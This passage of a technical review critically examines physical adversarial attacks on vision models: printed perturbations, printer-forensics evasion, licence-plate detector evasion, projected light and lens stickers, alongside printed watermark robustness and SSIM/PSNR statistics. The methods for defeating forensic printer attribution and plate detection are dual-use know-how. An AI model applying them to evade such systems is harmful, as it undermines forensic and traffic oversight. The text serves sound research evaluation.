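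However, these results rest on very few pictures. The estimator changed the outcome for three of them at ε = 4. If it made no difference, and each of the three was equally likely to go either way, all three would still go in its favour one time in eight. The evidence for zero accuracy is also weak. The model already got one unaltered picture wrong, so the attack caused at most five errors, and an attack that fails on 45 per cent of pictures would still succeed on five in a row about one time in twenty. The experiment used only one printer and one phone, so it also can't show whether a perturbation tuned to one machine would work on another.

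The straight-through attacks did worse than ordinary ones on the digital files. This makes sense, because the loss and its gradients were computed only on photographs, which had duller whites, softer edges and shifted colours. A deep network can respond quite differently to the same perturbation on a clean file.

So checking an attack on a computer before printing it could discard the pictures that work best on paper. The destruction rate also leaves out any picture that fools the model only after printing. The gap in accuracy between clean and altered photographs avoids this problem.

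### The simulated street scenes

Xu and colleagues also attacked an object detector in CARLA, a driving simulator, by altering only a patch within the scene. A patch on a street appears small and tilted in the camera image, so its pixels don't line up with those in the file. They therefore added differentiable rendering, which tracks how each pixel of the patch contributes to the rendered scene, and used the straight-through estimator for the remaining distortions.

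At ε = 8, the detector's average precision fell from 43.29 to 4.22 per cent. Average precision combines the share of objects a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct, over a range of confidence thresholds. Most adversarial patches have no bound like ε and are easy to see, so it would be remarkable if a change of 8 steps made a detector fail almost completely on a real street.

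But nobody printed a patch for this test or photographed one with a phone. The simulator supplied the perspective and lighting. The result supports the method for getting gradients through a complicated renderer, but it adds no printed pictures to the original six.

### Would anyone notice?

Xu's group call their perturbations imperceptible because the bounds are small. A change of 4 steps is 1.6 per cent of the full range, so the claim is more believable than for most physical attacks. But they did not show the prints to viewers or report SSIM. Other researchers have run viewer tests at bounds of 8 and 16, so a test would have been feasible here.

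Such a test should use the prints, since a printer can hide a perturbation from people as well as from a model. In their ballot experiment, Mahmood and colleagues treated changes of up to 8 steps as unnoticeable on a screen but allowed up to 16 on paper. This suggests that a perturbation could be harder to see on paper than in the file, but they judged the limits by eye on small grey pictures of empty bubbles, so the result may not hold for colour photographs.

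As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication or critique of the six-picture experiment. The closest large tests used ballots, and the attackers in those tests did not use the printed results to improve the attack. Mahmood and colleagues suggested that future attacks could at least account for the network that cleans up the scans.

Some of the same researchers have since run a much larger ballot study, *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026), in which they printed and scanned 144,000 adversarial examples. They used four models and six kinds of attack, each at six strengths, which gives 1,000 examples per combination if they divided them evenly. The attacks differ in how they limit the size of a perturbation. An epsilon bound is also called an ℓ∞ limit. An ℓ2 limit caps the sum of the squared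 changes, and an ℓ1 limit caps the sum of their absolute values. Under an ℓ1 limit, the attacker can make large changes to a few pixels and leave the rest unchanged.

On the digital files, the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks worked best. After printing and scanning, ℓ1 and ℓ2 were the most effective, depending on the model. A few strong changes may well survive halftoning better than many faint ones. If so, the epsilon bound that Xu's group used makes a printed attack harder, and their result is more impressive. Kamal and colleagues also compared digital perturbations with their printed versions, using SSIM and two other measures, and found that these measures did not capture which perturbations stay effective.

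### Codes that a camera can read from a print

Work on hidden messages gives much stronger evidence that faint changes can survive printing and photographing. StegaStamp hides 100 bits in a photograph. An encoder network adds a faint pattern that carries the message, and a decoder network reads the message from a photograph of the print. Its designers trained the two networks together, applying simulated distortions to the encoder's output before it reached the decoder, including tilt, blur, colour shifts, noise and JPEG compression.

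They then tested 105 pictures on three printers and three screens, with three cameras. Over all 1,890 photographs, the decoder recovered an average of 98.7 per cent of the bits, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Half of those photographs showed screens. For the printed pictures, the average over the nine combinations of printer and camera was slightly lower, at 98.2 per cent.

| Printer | Webcam | Phone | DSLR camera |
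|---|---|---|---|
| Office ("enterprise") printer | 95.9% | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| Consumer laser printer | 98.1% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| Commercial press | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.5% |

The printer mattered more than the camera. Even a few wrong bits can matter, because a message is useful only if the software can repair all of them. *StegaStamp* describes an error-correcting code that restores a 56-bit message when more than 95 per cent of the bits are right. With the office printer and the webcam, no more than 94 per cent of the bits were right in at least a quarter of the photographs.

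The designers also tested under favourable conditions, using a darkroom with fixed lighting, a camera on a tripod and photographs cropped by hand, though they did decode messages from hand-held videos with changing light and shadow. *Robust Invisible Hyperlinks in Physical Photographs Based on 3D Rendering Attacks*, which describes a rival system, argues that StegaStamp's simple camera model may fail under varied lighting and reports better recovery in many physical scenes. The darkroom results can't rule out that failure because the lighting was fixed.

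StegaStamp ran a much larger comparison similar to the one with six pictures. It trained the same pair of networks with different sets of distortions and tested each version with the consumer printer and the phone.

| Distortions during training | Bits recovered from prints |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Noise, colour changes and JPEG compression | 51% |
| Tilt and blur | 89% |
| All of these | 99% |

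Without the distortions, nothing readable survived. Tilt and blur accounted for most of the improvement, which is consistent with the concern about misaligned pixels in the straight-through attack. But the designers did not hold the pattern's visibility fixed, as an epsilon bound does, so part of the improvement could come from some encoders changing the picture more.

They also compared StegaStamp with three earlier systems, and this time they reported similarity scores. Shumeet Baluja's network hides one picture inside another, HiDDeN hides short messages, and Light Field Messaging sends messages from a screen to a camera.

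| System | SSIM | LPIPS | Bits recovered from prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baluja's network | 0.926 | 0.256 | 51% |
| Light Field Messaging | 0.910 | 0.315 | 61% |
| HiDDeN | 0.775 | 0.202 | 65% |
| StegaStamp | 0.927 | 0.194 | 99% |

Baluja's network and StegaStamp have practically the same SSIM, but Baluja's message is lost completely, with 51 per cent of bits recovered, while StegaStamp's comes through almost intact, with 99 per cent. The threshold reading therefore does not hold for hidden messages. HiDDeN has by far the lowest SSIM and still loses about a third of its bits. Light Field Messaging recovered 61 per cent of its bits from prints and 93 per cent from a phone screen at the same SSIM, so recovery also depends on the channel. The systems were built for messages and pictures of different sizes, so their recovery rates are not a fair comparison of the designs, but the gap between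 51 and 99 per cent is too large for that to matter much here.

The scores are not exact to three decimal places. In another test by the same designers, on 500 pictures, StegaStamp's SSIM was 0.905. The test also included versions trained for messages of different lengths, each tuned to recover at least 95 per cent of the bits. SSIM fell from 0.930 for 50-bit messages to 0.793 for 200-bit messages. So even when recovery is roughly constant, SSIM depends on how much information the pattern carries.

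Picking one label out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, a tenth of a StegaStamp message, so by that measure an attack is easier. But an attacker has to work with a model someone else trained, whereas StegaStamp's decoder was trained to detect the pattern its encoder adds. StegaStamp therefore shows that ordinary printers and phones can transmit faint patterns, but not that an attacker can find an equally faint pattern that survives printing and photographing and also fools a particular classifier.

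The designers write that the pattern is often very subtle in detailed textures but that people can sometimes see it in large smooth areas. This is their judgement rather than the result of a viewer test. They wanted a code that looks nicer than a barcode, and occasional visible marks in areas such as the sky are no great problem for that purpose.

### A low score and a robust code

*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), a much larger comparison, tested 32 methods of hiding watermarks in images against 34 ways of damaging or removing them. Twenty-six of the methods, including StegaStamp, alter an existing picture, and the others add the watermark while an AI system generates the picture. Among the 26, StegaStamp and a newer method, Robust-Wide, held up best, each getting between 8 and 11 per cent of its bits wrong on average on all five of the benchmark's picture collections. StegaStamp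 also had the worst similarity scores, with the lowest SSIM, the lowest PSNR and the highest LPIPS.

StegaStamp fits the expected trade-off, in which a code survives because it changes the picture more, but the other methods don't. Abud and colleagues found that methods with fewer wrong bits tended to have better similarity scores, the reverse of what the trade-off predicts. Their clearest counterexample is InvisMark, which had the highest PSNR, about 50 decibels, and was still competitive on robustness. Better design can apparently improve both similarity and robustness, so differences in scores between methods partly reflect how good the designs are.

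StegaStamp had the best SSIM in its designers' table and the worst in this one, partly because this one includes newer rivals. Another reason is probably the way each table treats older systems such as HiDDeN, which works on pictures of 128 by 128 pixels. StegaStamp's designers enlarged HiDDeN's whole output to 400 by 400 pixels before scoring it, which blurs the picture itself. At its original size, HiDDeN scored 0.940, above StegaStamp's 0.927. The benchmark instead enlarges only the perturbation and adds it to the sharp original. The choice of procedure can therefore reverse the ranking of the same two watermarks.

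The benchmark also complicates the idea that only broad patterns survive. StegaStamp's perturbation is strongest at medium to high spatial frequencies, so much of it is fairly fine detail, which a decoder trained on blurred and tilted pictures can evidently read.

None of these watermarks was printed. The closest test imitates a slightly angled photograph of a screen by shrinking the picture, tilting it, adding noise and compressing it twice. The averages also include attacks in which an image generator redraws the whole picture, which has little to do with printing. It is especially uncertain whether InvisMark's good average would hold in print, because its errors rose steeply under even light JPEG compression, and most phones compress every photograph they take.

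## A simulated printer: fidelity and success measured side by side

Optimising an attack with a real printer in the loop is slow, and Xu's group needed 113 printouts for six pictures. A neural network that imitates the printer needs real prints only for training. It can then simulate a print of any picture almost at once, and software can compute gradients through it. *Print and Scan Simulation for Adversarial Attacks on Printed Images* (Purnekar, Tondi and colleagues, 2025) uses such networks to attack two systems. It reports PSNR alongside success after printing, which few studies do, so its results can be used to check whether the attacks that change a picture more are the ones that survive.

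### Training a network to imitate a printer

Earlier software simulated printing with formulas, such as the tone curve that Ferrara and colleagues used. Purnekar and colleagues object that these formulas need many device-specific values that are hard to measure, such as a particular scanner's blur. They instead trained networks on the original files of 100 face pictures and scans of those pictures printed on one Kyocera laser printer, all cut into patches of 256 by 256 pixels.

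Each of their two simulators is a generative adversarial network, in which two networks compete. (The word "adversarial" refers here to the competition, not to an attack.) The generator, G, turns a digital patch x into a simulated scan. The discriminator, D, receives either a simulated scan or the real one, s, and estimates the probability that it is real. For the first simulator, called Pix2Pix, training solves

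$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log D(x,s)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1-D(x,G(x))\big)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,|s-G(x)|.$$

D improves by raising the first two terms, and G improves by lowering the second, which falls when D mistakes simulated scans for real ones. The last term, weighted by λ, is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the simulated and real scans. This difference is meaningful only if the file and the scan line up, so the researchers aligned the patches and dropped those that wouldn't align, which left 4,678 pairs.

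The second simulator, a CycleGAN, doesn't need aligned pairs. It has another generator that turns scans back into digital files, and its training penalises any difference between a picture and the same picture after it has passed through both generators.

The attacker then adds the simulators to the random changes over which an EOT attack averages. In the attack on printed pages, each random change rotates the picture by 2 to 10 degrees, enlarges it slightly and shifts it by 5 pixels. It may also alter brightness and contrast, and it includes each simulator with a probability of 50 per cent. If a simulator smooths away part of a perturbation, that part adds nothing to the loss when the simulator is included. The search therefore moves towards patterns that the simulated printer preserves, though a real printer may not preserve the same ones. The study of camera processing found that a simulator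 can produce realistic images and still give poor gradients.

### An earlier simulator

Jan and colleagues, whose plain iterative attack almost never produced the intended label after printing, had trained the same two kinds of network in 2019 on 200 printed and photographed ImageNet pictures. Their method, D2P, first uses the simulator to turn the original picture into a simulated photograph. An EOT attack then adds the perturbation to that photograph, so the perturbation itself never passes through the simulator.

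They chose this design because the first printing does most of the damage. When they printed and photographed 30 unaltered pictures, the average SSIM with the original files was 0.69. Three further rounds, each using the previous round's photographs, gave 0.54, 0.49 and 0.42. A picture that has already lost the detail a printer removes should lose less in the next print.

To test the method, they attacked 102 pictures, aimed each attack at the least-likely label, and photographed the prints from straight ahead.

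| Attack | ε | Photographs with the intended label | Photographs with the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative | 30 | 0% | 69% |
| Plain iterative | 70 | 1% | 45% |
| RP2 | 30 | 55% | 17% |
| EOT | 30 | 78% | 3% |
| D2P with CycleGAN | 30 | 85% | 0% |
| D2P with Pix2Pix | 30 | 91% | 0% |

The choice of attack affected success more than the size of the permitted change. The plain and EOT attacks at ε = 30 used the same starting pictures, printer, phone and step size, but switching from the plain attack to EOT raised success from 0 to 78 per cent. More than doubling the plain attack's bound raised it by only 1 percentage point.

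The further rise from 78 to 91 per cent, about 13 pictures, is harder to interpret because D2P's bound of 30 limits the distance from the simulated photograph. The final picture therefore differs from the original file by the perturbation plus the fading, blur and colour shift that the simulator added. Its SSIM with the original could be much lower than that of an EOT picture with the same bound, but Jan and colleagues don't report either score.

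D2P kept its advantage under other conditions. With the print turned by 45 degrees, D2P produced the intended label 62 per cent of the time and EOT 33 per cent. With a different phone, the figures were 90 and 68 per cent. With a sharper laser printer, D2P's success rose to 97 per cent, and Jan and colleagues attribute the rise to a simulator that had overestimated the losses. However, EOT, which uses no simulator, rose to 91 per cent on the same printer, so the better printer probably explains most of the improvement.

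### Hiding which printer made a page

Purnekar and colleagues first attacked a forensic classifier that identifies which of 12 laser printers produced a page. Its training pictures came from the collection of printed faces in *VIPPrint* (Ferreira, Nowroozi and Barni, 2021), which also describes the traces that such classifiers can use. Vibration and uneven speed inside a printer leave faint periodic stripes called banding. Disturbances of the drum and roller leave similar marks, called jitter, at other frequencies, and each printer's halftone has its own texture.

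The attacker scans a printed page, alters the scan to hide these traces, and prints it again on the same machine, which adds fresh traces. Most attacks don't face this problem. Printing a picture of a dog, for example, doesn't add features that help a classifier recognize the dog.

Suppose a printer leaves stripes 4 grey levels strong, and the classifier recognises the printer whenever the stripes are stronger than 2. Reducing the stripes in the scan by 3 leaves a strength of 1, which fools the classifier on the file. Reprinting adds another 4, bringing the strength to 5, and the classifier recognises the printer again. To end below 2, the attacker would have to subtract more than 6, which reverses the stripes in the file. Even this works only if the new stripes land exactly where the old ones did. If they don't, the attacker has to mask them with something stronger.

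Reprinting did not protect the classifier at first. In *Attacking and Defending Printer Source Attribution Classifiers in the Physical Domain* (Ferreira and Barni, 2022), printing a page a second time, with no perturbation, fooled an earlier version of the classifier more than 70 per cent of the time. That version had not been trained on pages with two layers of traces. The researchers then trained it further on 200 reprinted pages, each labelled with the last printer used, after which plain iterative attacks succeeded on fewer than 10 per cent of reprinted pages.

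Purnekar and colleagues attacked the retrained classifier on 20 pages, each divided into 81 patches. For each page, the classifier names the printer that gets the most votes from the ten patches with the strongest fine detail. Besides the iterative gradient attack, they tested the Carlini–Wagner attack, which balances the size of the change against its effect on the model. Before printing, all six attacks in the table fooled the classifier on more than 96 per cent of patches. The last three columns give success after printing and scanning. The bounds are on a scale of 0 to 255.

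| Attack | ε | PSNR of the file | All patches | Ten detailed patches | Whole pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative gradient | 8 | 36.14 dB | 27.20% | 15.5% | 10% |
| With EOT | 38 | 20.08 dB | 75.33% | 33.5% | 25% |
| With EOT and simulators | 102 | 13.12 dB | 85.79% | 69.0% | 70% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 26 | 33.86 dB | 22.82% | 14.0% | 10% |
| With EOT | 38 | 19.52 dB | 64.94% | 28.0% | 20% |
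| With EOT and simulators | 102 | 12.19 dB | 79.92% | 56.5% | 65% |

The simulators helped the gradient attack much more when success is counted by whole page than by patch. The attack succeeded on 2 of 20 pages without EOT, 5 with it and 14 with the simulators. Across all patches, EOT nearly tripled the success rate and the simulators seemed to add only another 10 points, but most of those patches don't count towards the classifier's decision. Purnekar and colleagues give no error rate for reprinted but unaltered scans, so part of the 27.20 per cent for the plain attack may come from the second printing alone.

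### Why the PSNR fell

Within each family of attacks, success rose as PSNR fell, which is the expected trade-off. But each time the researchers added something to the method, they also allowed larger changes. For the gradient attack, they raised ε from 8 to 38 and then to 102. They also ran both EOT versions for 500 steps, compared with 100 for the plain attack, and increased the step size each time.

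A PSNR of 36.14 decibels corresponds to a typical (root mean square) change of about 4 levels per pixel, 20.08 to about 25, and 13.12 to about 56. The typical change grew about 14-fold from the plain attack to the one with simulators, while the permitted change grew about 13-fold. Nearly all of the fall in PSNR therefore reflects the limits the researchers chose, and the table can't show how much of the extra success came from the larger change and how much from the simulators.

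Running EOT alone at ε = 102 and EOT with the simulators at ε = 38 would have helped to separate the effect of the simulators from that of the larger ε. If the first run had also fooled the classifier on 14 pages, the simulators would have added nothing. If the second had, the lower fidelity would have been unnecessary. Athalye and colleagues had expected a more detailed model of the printer to allow smaller changes. These results don't test this, because the attack with the best model of the printer also made the largest changes.

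Purnekar and colleagues also calculated PSNR only for patches on which the attack succeeded. Their results therefore don't allow a direct test of the all-else-equal reading, which would compare the PSNR of patches that survived printing with that of patches that failed, under one attack with one bound.

The earlier experiment by Ferreira and Barni suggests the opposite. They used a simpler form of EOT, with random zoom, brightness and noise, and limited its changes to 1 per cent of the pixel range, or about 2.5 levels. If that limit works in the usual way, PSNR can't fall below 40 decibels. After reprinting, the attack fooled the retrained classifier on 39 of 100 pages. The two plain attacks had PSNRs of about 35 and 25 decibels in the digital files and succeeded on fewer than 10 per cent of pages. So the attack that changed the scans least was the most successful, assuming the researchers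 printed the same versions of the plain attacks that they measured.

They kept the limit tight because a large perturbation can change which ten patches contain the most detail, so the classifier may use patches that the attacker did not alter. With a small perturbation, 70 to 80 per cent of the chosen patches stayed the same after reprinting. Purnekar and colleagues avoided the problem by altering every patch. Their EOT attack without simulators allowed changes 15 times as large but fooled the classifier on only 5 of 20 pages. Twenty pages are too few to show that it was worse than the earlier attack, but there is no sign that the larger changes helped.

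### Licence plates

The second target was a detector that finds licence plates in photographs of cars. Each attack could alter only the plate and succeeded if the detector missed the plate or took it for background. Purnekar and colleagues printed the altered pictures, laid the prints flat on a table and photographed them with a hand-held phone under indoor light. For this target they used only the CycleGAN simulator because its output on plates was more stable.

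| Attack | ε | Steps | PSNR within the plate | Files | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative gradient | 16 | 30 | 24.46 dB | 20 of 20 | not reported |
| With EOT | 16 | 40 | 23.71 dB | 19 of 20 | 11 of 19 (57.89%) |
| With EOT and simulator | 48 | 60 | 22.24 dB | 19 of 20 | 14 of 19 (73.68%) |

Purnekar and colleagues write that the plain attack lost its effectiveness in the physical test, but they leave its results out of their table of printed images. Those results would be the most informative, because the plain attack and the EOT attack had the same bound and nearly the same PSNR. Comparing them after printing would show the effect of the method with fidelity almost fixed. If the plain attack failed on nearly every print, a 0.75-decibel difference in PSNR could hardly explain why EOT worked on 11.

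The comparison they do report has the same problem as the one for printers, because the attack that used the simulator also had a bound three times as large and 50 per cent more steps. It also rests on only three pictures. If two attacks were equally good and each worked on about two thirds of prints, one would lead by three or more prints about 40 per cent of the time by chance. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), which tested printed patterns meant for overhead cameras, also had a small sample. It found a success rate of 12.1 per cent in simulation and an upper bound of 13.3 per cent for real prints, and concluded that the physical sample was too small to reveal any gap. It also found that much of the apparent success against detectors comes from covering the target, which any object of similar size would do.

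The plate experiment has no comparable control, such as plates printed with random noise of the same strength or a count of the unaltered plates the detector found after printing.

A bound of 16 levels should keep PSNR at or above 24.05 decibels, but the EOT attack's PSNR is 23.71. This is probably because the attack works on a copy shrunk to 300 by 300 pixels, which the software then enlarges, and this resizing also changes the picture. PSNR also depends on the area measured. If a plate filled 2 per cent of a photograph, the change that scores 22.24 decibels within the plate would score about 39 over the whole photograph.

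### From PSNR to SSIM

Purnekar and colleagues don't report SSIM between the original and attacked pictures, and their PSNR values aren't enough to calculate it. PSNR depends only on the average squared difference over the whole picture, while SSIM also depends on the contrast within each window, as the checkerboard and stripes showed on textured and flat areas.

*Understanding SSIM* (2020) describes a direct mathematical link between SSIM without its constants and the mean squared difference within each window. But *Estimating SSIM from MSE for DCT-Based Compressed Images* (2026) points out that the formulas connecting the two scores also need information about both images. *Scalable SSIM Estimation from PSNR for Per-Title and Context-Adaptive Encoding Workflows* (2026) attributes the connection to the covariance of the two images and cites earlier work that found the scores related but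 not interchangeable.

The table gives the SSIM that would correspond to each of the three PSNR values from the gradient attack on printers if the perturbation were uncorrelated with the picture and equally strong everywhere.

| PSNR | Flat area | Texture, variance 400 | Busy texture, variance 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36.14 dB | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.995 |
| 20.08 dB | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 13.12 dB | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.51 |

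In any one column, SSIM falls with PSNR. Purnekar and colleagues used the same pages for all three attacks, and the PSNR gaps between the attacks are large, so SSIM would very probably have ranked them in the same order as PSNR. The order can change across different pictures. Busy texture at 20.08 decibels has a higher SSIM than a flat area at 36.14. The plate attacks are only 1.5 decibels apart, so SSIM could rank them either way. In the worked example, the uniform brightening had a PSNR about 2 decibels lower than the checkerboard but a much higher SSIM.

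### Grading the simulators

Purnekar and colleagues used SSIM to measure how closely simulated scans matched real ones, not to evaluate the attacks. The average was 0.84 for Pix2Pix and 0.87 for the CycleGAN. The researchers had also used SSIM on a set of printed pictures to decide when to stop training the CycleGAN, which may have raised its score a little.

It is hard to say whether 0.84 is good without knowing how the unprocessed digital patches score against the same scans. Jan and colleagues' Pix2Pix simulator, for example, was trained on 200 pictures and had an SSIM of only 0.45 with real photographs, whereas the original files in their repeated-printing test had 0.69. By this score, an unaltered picture would have imitated the printer better than the simulator did, although the two figures come from different sets of pictures and slight misalignment could have lowered the first. Despite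 the simulator's low SSIM, attacks built with it produced the intended label on 91 per cent of prints.

Simulating photographs more accurately didn't make the attack more successful either. Jan and colleagues found that CycleGAN's output was closer to real photographs than Pix2Pix's (an LPIPS of 0.28 against 0.38) but led to slightly fewer successful attacks. Starting from real photographs instead of simulated ones gave a success rate of 84 per cent, no better than with either simulator. They suggest that the simulators' small distortions remove some of the original picture's features, making it easier to attack.

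## Attacks scored by similarity after camera capture

Purnekar and colleagues measured PSNR on the digital files before printing. A projector attack has no altered file to measure, so researchers compute SSIM from photographs. The score therefore describes the picture the model receives, including any changes caused by the projector, the room and the camera, but it contains no information about the model.

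### A projector that adds faint light

Huang and Ling (2020), in *SPAA*, pointed a projector and a camera at objects about 1.5 metres away and searched for patterns of light that would make a classifier misclassify the photograph. The pattern looks quite different on an object than in the projector's file because it arrives at an angle, misses any part of the scene in shadow, and mixes with the colour of the surface. If a surface reflects 60 per cent of red light and 10 per cent of blue, a change in the projected light that adds 12 levels to the photograph in red may add only 2 in blue.

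The researchers trained a neural network, PCNet, to predict the photograph from the image sent to the projector. One part of PCNet maps each projector pixel to its place in the camera's view, and the other models how the projected light changes the colour there. The network also takes as input a mask marking the parts of the scene the projector can reach. For each of 13 scenes, they projected and photographed 500 training images, which took three minutes. Training took another six and a half minutes.

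Software can compute gradients through PCNet, so the attacker can look for a projector image x′ that solves

$$\min_{x'}\;-f_t\big(\hat\pi(x')\big)+\big\lVert\hat\pi(x')-I_s\big\rVert_2 .$$

Here π̂(x′) is PCNet's predicted photograph, f_t is the probability the classifier gives to the attacker's target label, and I_s is a real photograph of the scene under plain grey light from the projector. The first term rewards success and the second penalises visible change. The researchers used SSIM and pixel differences to train PCNet, but SSIM is not part of this trade-off.

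Minimising the two terms together worked less well than alternating between them. At each of 50 steps, the program checks the predicted photograph. If the target label has a probability below 0.9, or the photograph differs from I_s by less than a set distance, the program strengthens the attack. Otherwise it makes the pattern fainter. At the end it keeps the faintest pattern that still fools the classifier in simulation. The set distance is a minimum size for the change, unlike an epsilon bound, which is a maximum. Huang and Ling added this minimum because patterns that only just work in simulation tend to fail in the real scene.

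An attack's score compares the photograph taken under grey light with the one taken under the adversarial pattern. The grey photograph already includes light from the projector, so the score doesn't measure the effect of switching the projector on, which a person in the room might notice first.

### Success against SSIM

For each classifier, the researchers tried ten wrong labels in each of the 13 scenes, or 130 attacks per setting. The table shows two of the three classifiers. For the third, VGG-16, the share of attacks that produced the wanted label fell between the other two or tied with them in every row. Colour difference is given as ΔE, which is designed to match how different two colours look. A lower ΔE means the colours are closer.

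| Attack | Inception v3: SSIM | Colour difference | Wanted label | ResNet-18: SSIM | Colour difference | Wanted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAA, floor of 5 | 0.937 | 2.59 | 41.5% | 0.940 | 2.70 | 73.1% |
| SPAA, floor of 7 | 0.904 | 3.14 | 67.7% | 0.907 | 3.35 | 92.3% |
| SPAA, floor of 9 | 0.872 | 3.77 | 76.2% | 0.874 | 4.07 | 95.4% |
| SPAA, floor of 11 | 0.843 | 4.39 | 76.9% | 0.846 | 4.79 | 97.7% |
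| Two-step attack | 0.949 | 2.69 | 20.0% | 0.943 | 2.82 | 40.8% |
| Single block | 0.973 | 2.46 | 0% | 0.976 | 2.40 | 0% |

Within SPAA, success rises as SSIM falls, for every classifier and at every step. This is the clearest support so far for the all-else-equal reading, because the scenes, labels, projector and camera stay the same and only the floor changes. But the gains shrink quickly. On Inception v3, raising the floor from 9 to 11 lowered SSIM by about 0.03, and only one more attack out of 130 succeeded.

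The comparison between methods also supports SSIM as a predictor, which the 2016 photographs gave no reason to expect. For each classifier, ranking all six rows by SSIM gives exactly the reverse of their ranking by success. This result deserves some weight, but the two rival methods fail for reasons that have little to do with similarity.

The two-step attack first alters the photograph digitally, then uses another network to work out what the projector should show to produce it. The first step doesn't account for the projector, so it may require changes in a shadow that no light can reach. On ResNet-18, this attack has an SSIM of 0.943, against 0.940 for SPAA at the lowest floor, yet it succeeds 32 percentage points less often. When SPAA's floor rose from 5 to 7, SSIM fell by 0.033 and the success rate rose by 19 points. At that rate, the 0.003 difference in SSIM accounts for about 2 of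 the 32 points, and the other 30 must come from the method.

The single-block attack lights up one coloured square that covers less than 3 per cent of the projector's image. It has the best SSIM in the table because most of the picture is unchanged, but Huang and Ling consider it less stealthy because the square is easy to see. The attack fails because a classifier rarely classifies one plain square as any particular object.

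A different similarity score gives a different ranking. By Euclidean distance, the single block changed the ResNet-18 photographs by 8.0, the two-step attack by 7.7 and SPAA at the lowest floor by 6.3, so the most successful of the three attacks changed the picture least. The definition of success also matters. If any wrong label counts as success, the two-step attack and SPAA at the lowest floor tie on all three classifiers, succeeding in 11 of 13 scenes on Inception v3 and in all 13 on the other two.

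The ranking also fails when the classifier varies. At the lowest floor, SPAA had nearly the same SSIM on Inception v3 and ResNet-18, but its success rates were 41.5 and 73.1 per cent respectively. It also succeeded more often on ResNet-18 at an SSIM of 0.940 than on Inception v3 at 0.904. An SSIM threshold fitted to one model would be badly wrong for the other, even with the score computed after capture.

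This SSIM is also no use for prediction, because the attacker has to project the pattern and photograph the result to compute it, and by then the classifier's answer is available. PCNet could predict the photograph so that SSIM can be computed in advance. Its predictions had an average SSIM of 0.947 with real photographs of 200 colourful test patterns per scene. That is about as far from 1 as the scores of the faintest attacks, although PCNet's errors are presumably smaller for faint patterns.

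### Moving the camera

Huang and Ling kept the camera fixed, and they list sensitivity to room light as a limitation. *CAPAA* (2025), a later projector attack designed to fool several classifiers with one pattern, also tests other camera positions. In one example, after the camera moved by 30 degrees, SPAA failed in every attempt and CAPAA succeeded twice. An object completely blocked some patterns from view. The two photographs from the new position would then be nearly identical and SSIM would be close to 1, so this is one situation where a high score after capture reliably means failure.

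*CAPAA* also compares its attack with and without a component that steers the light towards the areas classifiers rely on. The two versions had practically the same average success rate, but the one with the component did better on SSIM, colour difference and two other measures. The better design thus increased similarity without reducing success, much as the better watermarks did.

*VIPA* (2026) optimises a projection for many viewpoints. For one scene, an envelope, it uses 18 camera positions for training and another 20 for testing. At each position, it computes SSIM between the ordinary photograph and the one taken under the adversarial light. Each test photograph therefore has both an SSIM score and a classifier label, so the two could be compared picture by picture.

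### Dots on the lens

Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, put the attack on the camera itself. They printed small dots on transparent film and stuck the film over the lens. A dot so close to the lens is far out of focus, so it appears in the photograph as a soft, translucent smudge. They model each pixel x near a dot as a blend of its original value and the dot's colour γ:

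$$x'=(1-\alpha)\,x+\alpha\,\gamma,\qquad \alpha=\alpha_{\max}\exp\!\Big(-\big(\rho^2/r^2\big)^{\beta}\Big).$$

Here ρ is the distance from the centre of the smudge, r is the smudge's radius, and β controls how sharply the smudge fades. If α is 0.3, a dark dot with a value of 50 changes a bright pixel with a value of 200 to 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 50 = 155.

An optimiser that could choose all of these numbers freely would produce smudges that no printer and lens can make, so Li and colleagues first measured real ones. They kept the camera still and photographed the same scene with and without a printed dot in front of the lens. They then added a simulated smudge to the clean photograph and adjusted the smudge to maximise the SSIM between the two photographs. After doing this for 50 dots, they fixed the radius, opacity and fading for all later attacks and allowed only ten colours.

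SSIM is a sound measure here because the two pictures show the same scene and line up, since the camera didn't move. Apart from noise, any difference between them comes from errors in the simulated smudge. The score is probably not very sensitive to the smudge's exact opacity, because a broad smudge mostly shifts brightness, and such shifts barely change SSIM in well-lit areas. The researchers got reasonable starting values for colour from a separate test with 50 printed colours.

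However, the fitting doesn't indicate whether an attack will survive, because it doesn't involve the classifier. A dot that fails to fool the classifier can be simulated just as accurately as one that succeeds. The researchers also used the same fitted smudge for every attack, so they had no range of scores to compare with a range of success rates.

To build an attack, they added one dot at a time, trying every allowed colour at every point on a 45 by 45 grid and keeping the best combination. They then fine-tuned the positions. Each sticker had to work on all pictures of a given kind of object. They then put six-dot stickers on a real camera and filmed each object from changing angles and distances. ResNet-50 classified 1,000 frames per video.

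| Object | Label the attacker wanted | Wanted label | Other wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | mouse | 54.8% | 18.1% | 27.1% |
| Keyboard | space bar | 52.2% | 15.8% | 32.0% |
| Street sign | guitar pick | 60.5% | 20.1% | 19.4% |
| Street sign | envelope | 52.5% | 25.3% | 22.2% |
| Coffee mug | candle | 42.7% | 24.3% | 33.0% |

The average for the target label is about 52 per cent. The 49.6 per cent in the paper's abstract matches a digital test with ten dots. The real stickers did better than their simulated versions, which caused 36 per cent of keyboard pictures to be classified as mice and 34 per cent of street sign pictures as guitar picks. This comparison is loose because the digital tests covered many different keyboards and signs, while each video showed one object in neighbouring frames that were nearly identical.

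The results table has no videos filmed without a sticker. On the ImageNet test pictures, the classifier mislabelled 15 per cent of unaltered keyboards and 36 per cent of unaltered street signs, so some of the "other" errors would probably have happened without the sticker. Ordinary error is a less likely explanation for the wanted labels, since the classifier never called an unaltered keyboard a mouse or an unaltered sign a guitar pick.

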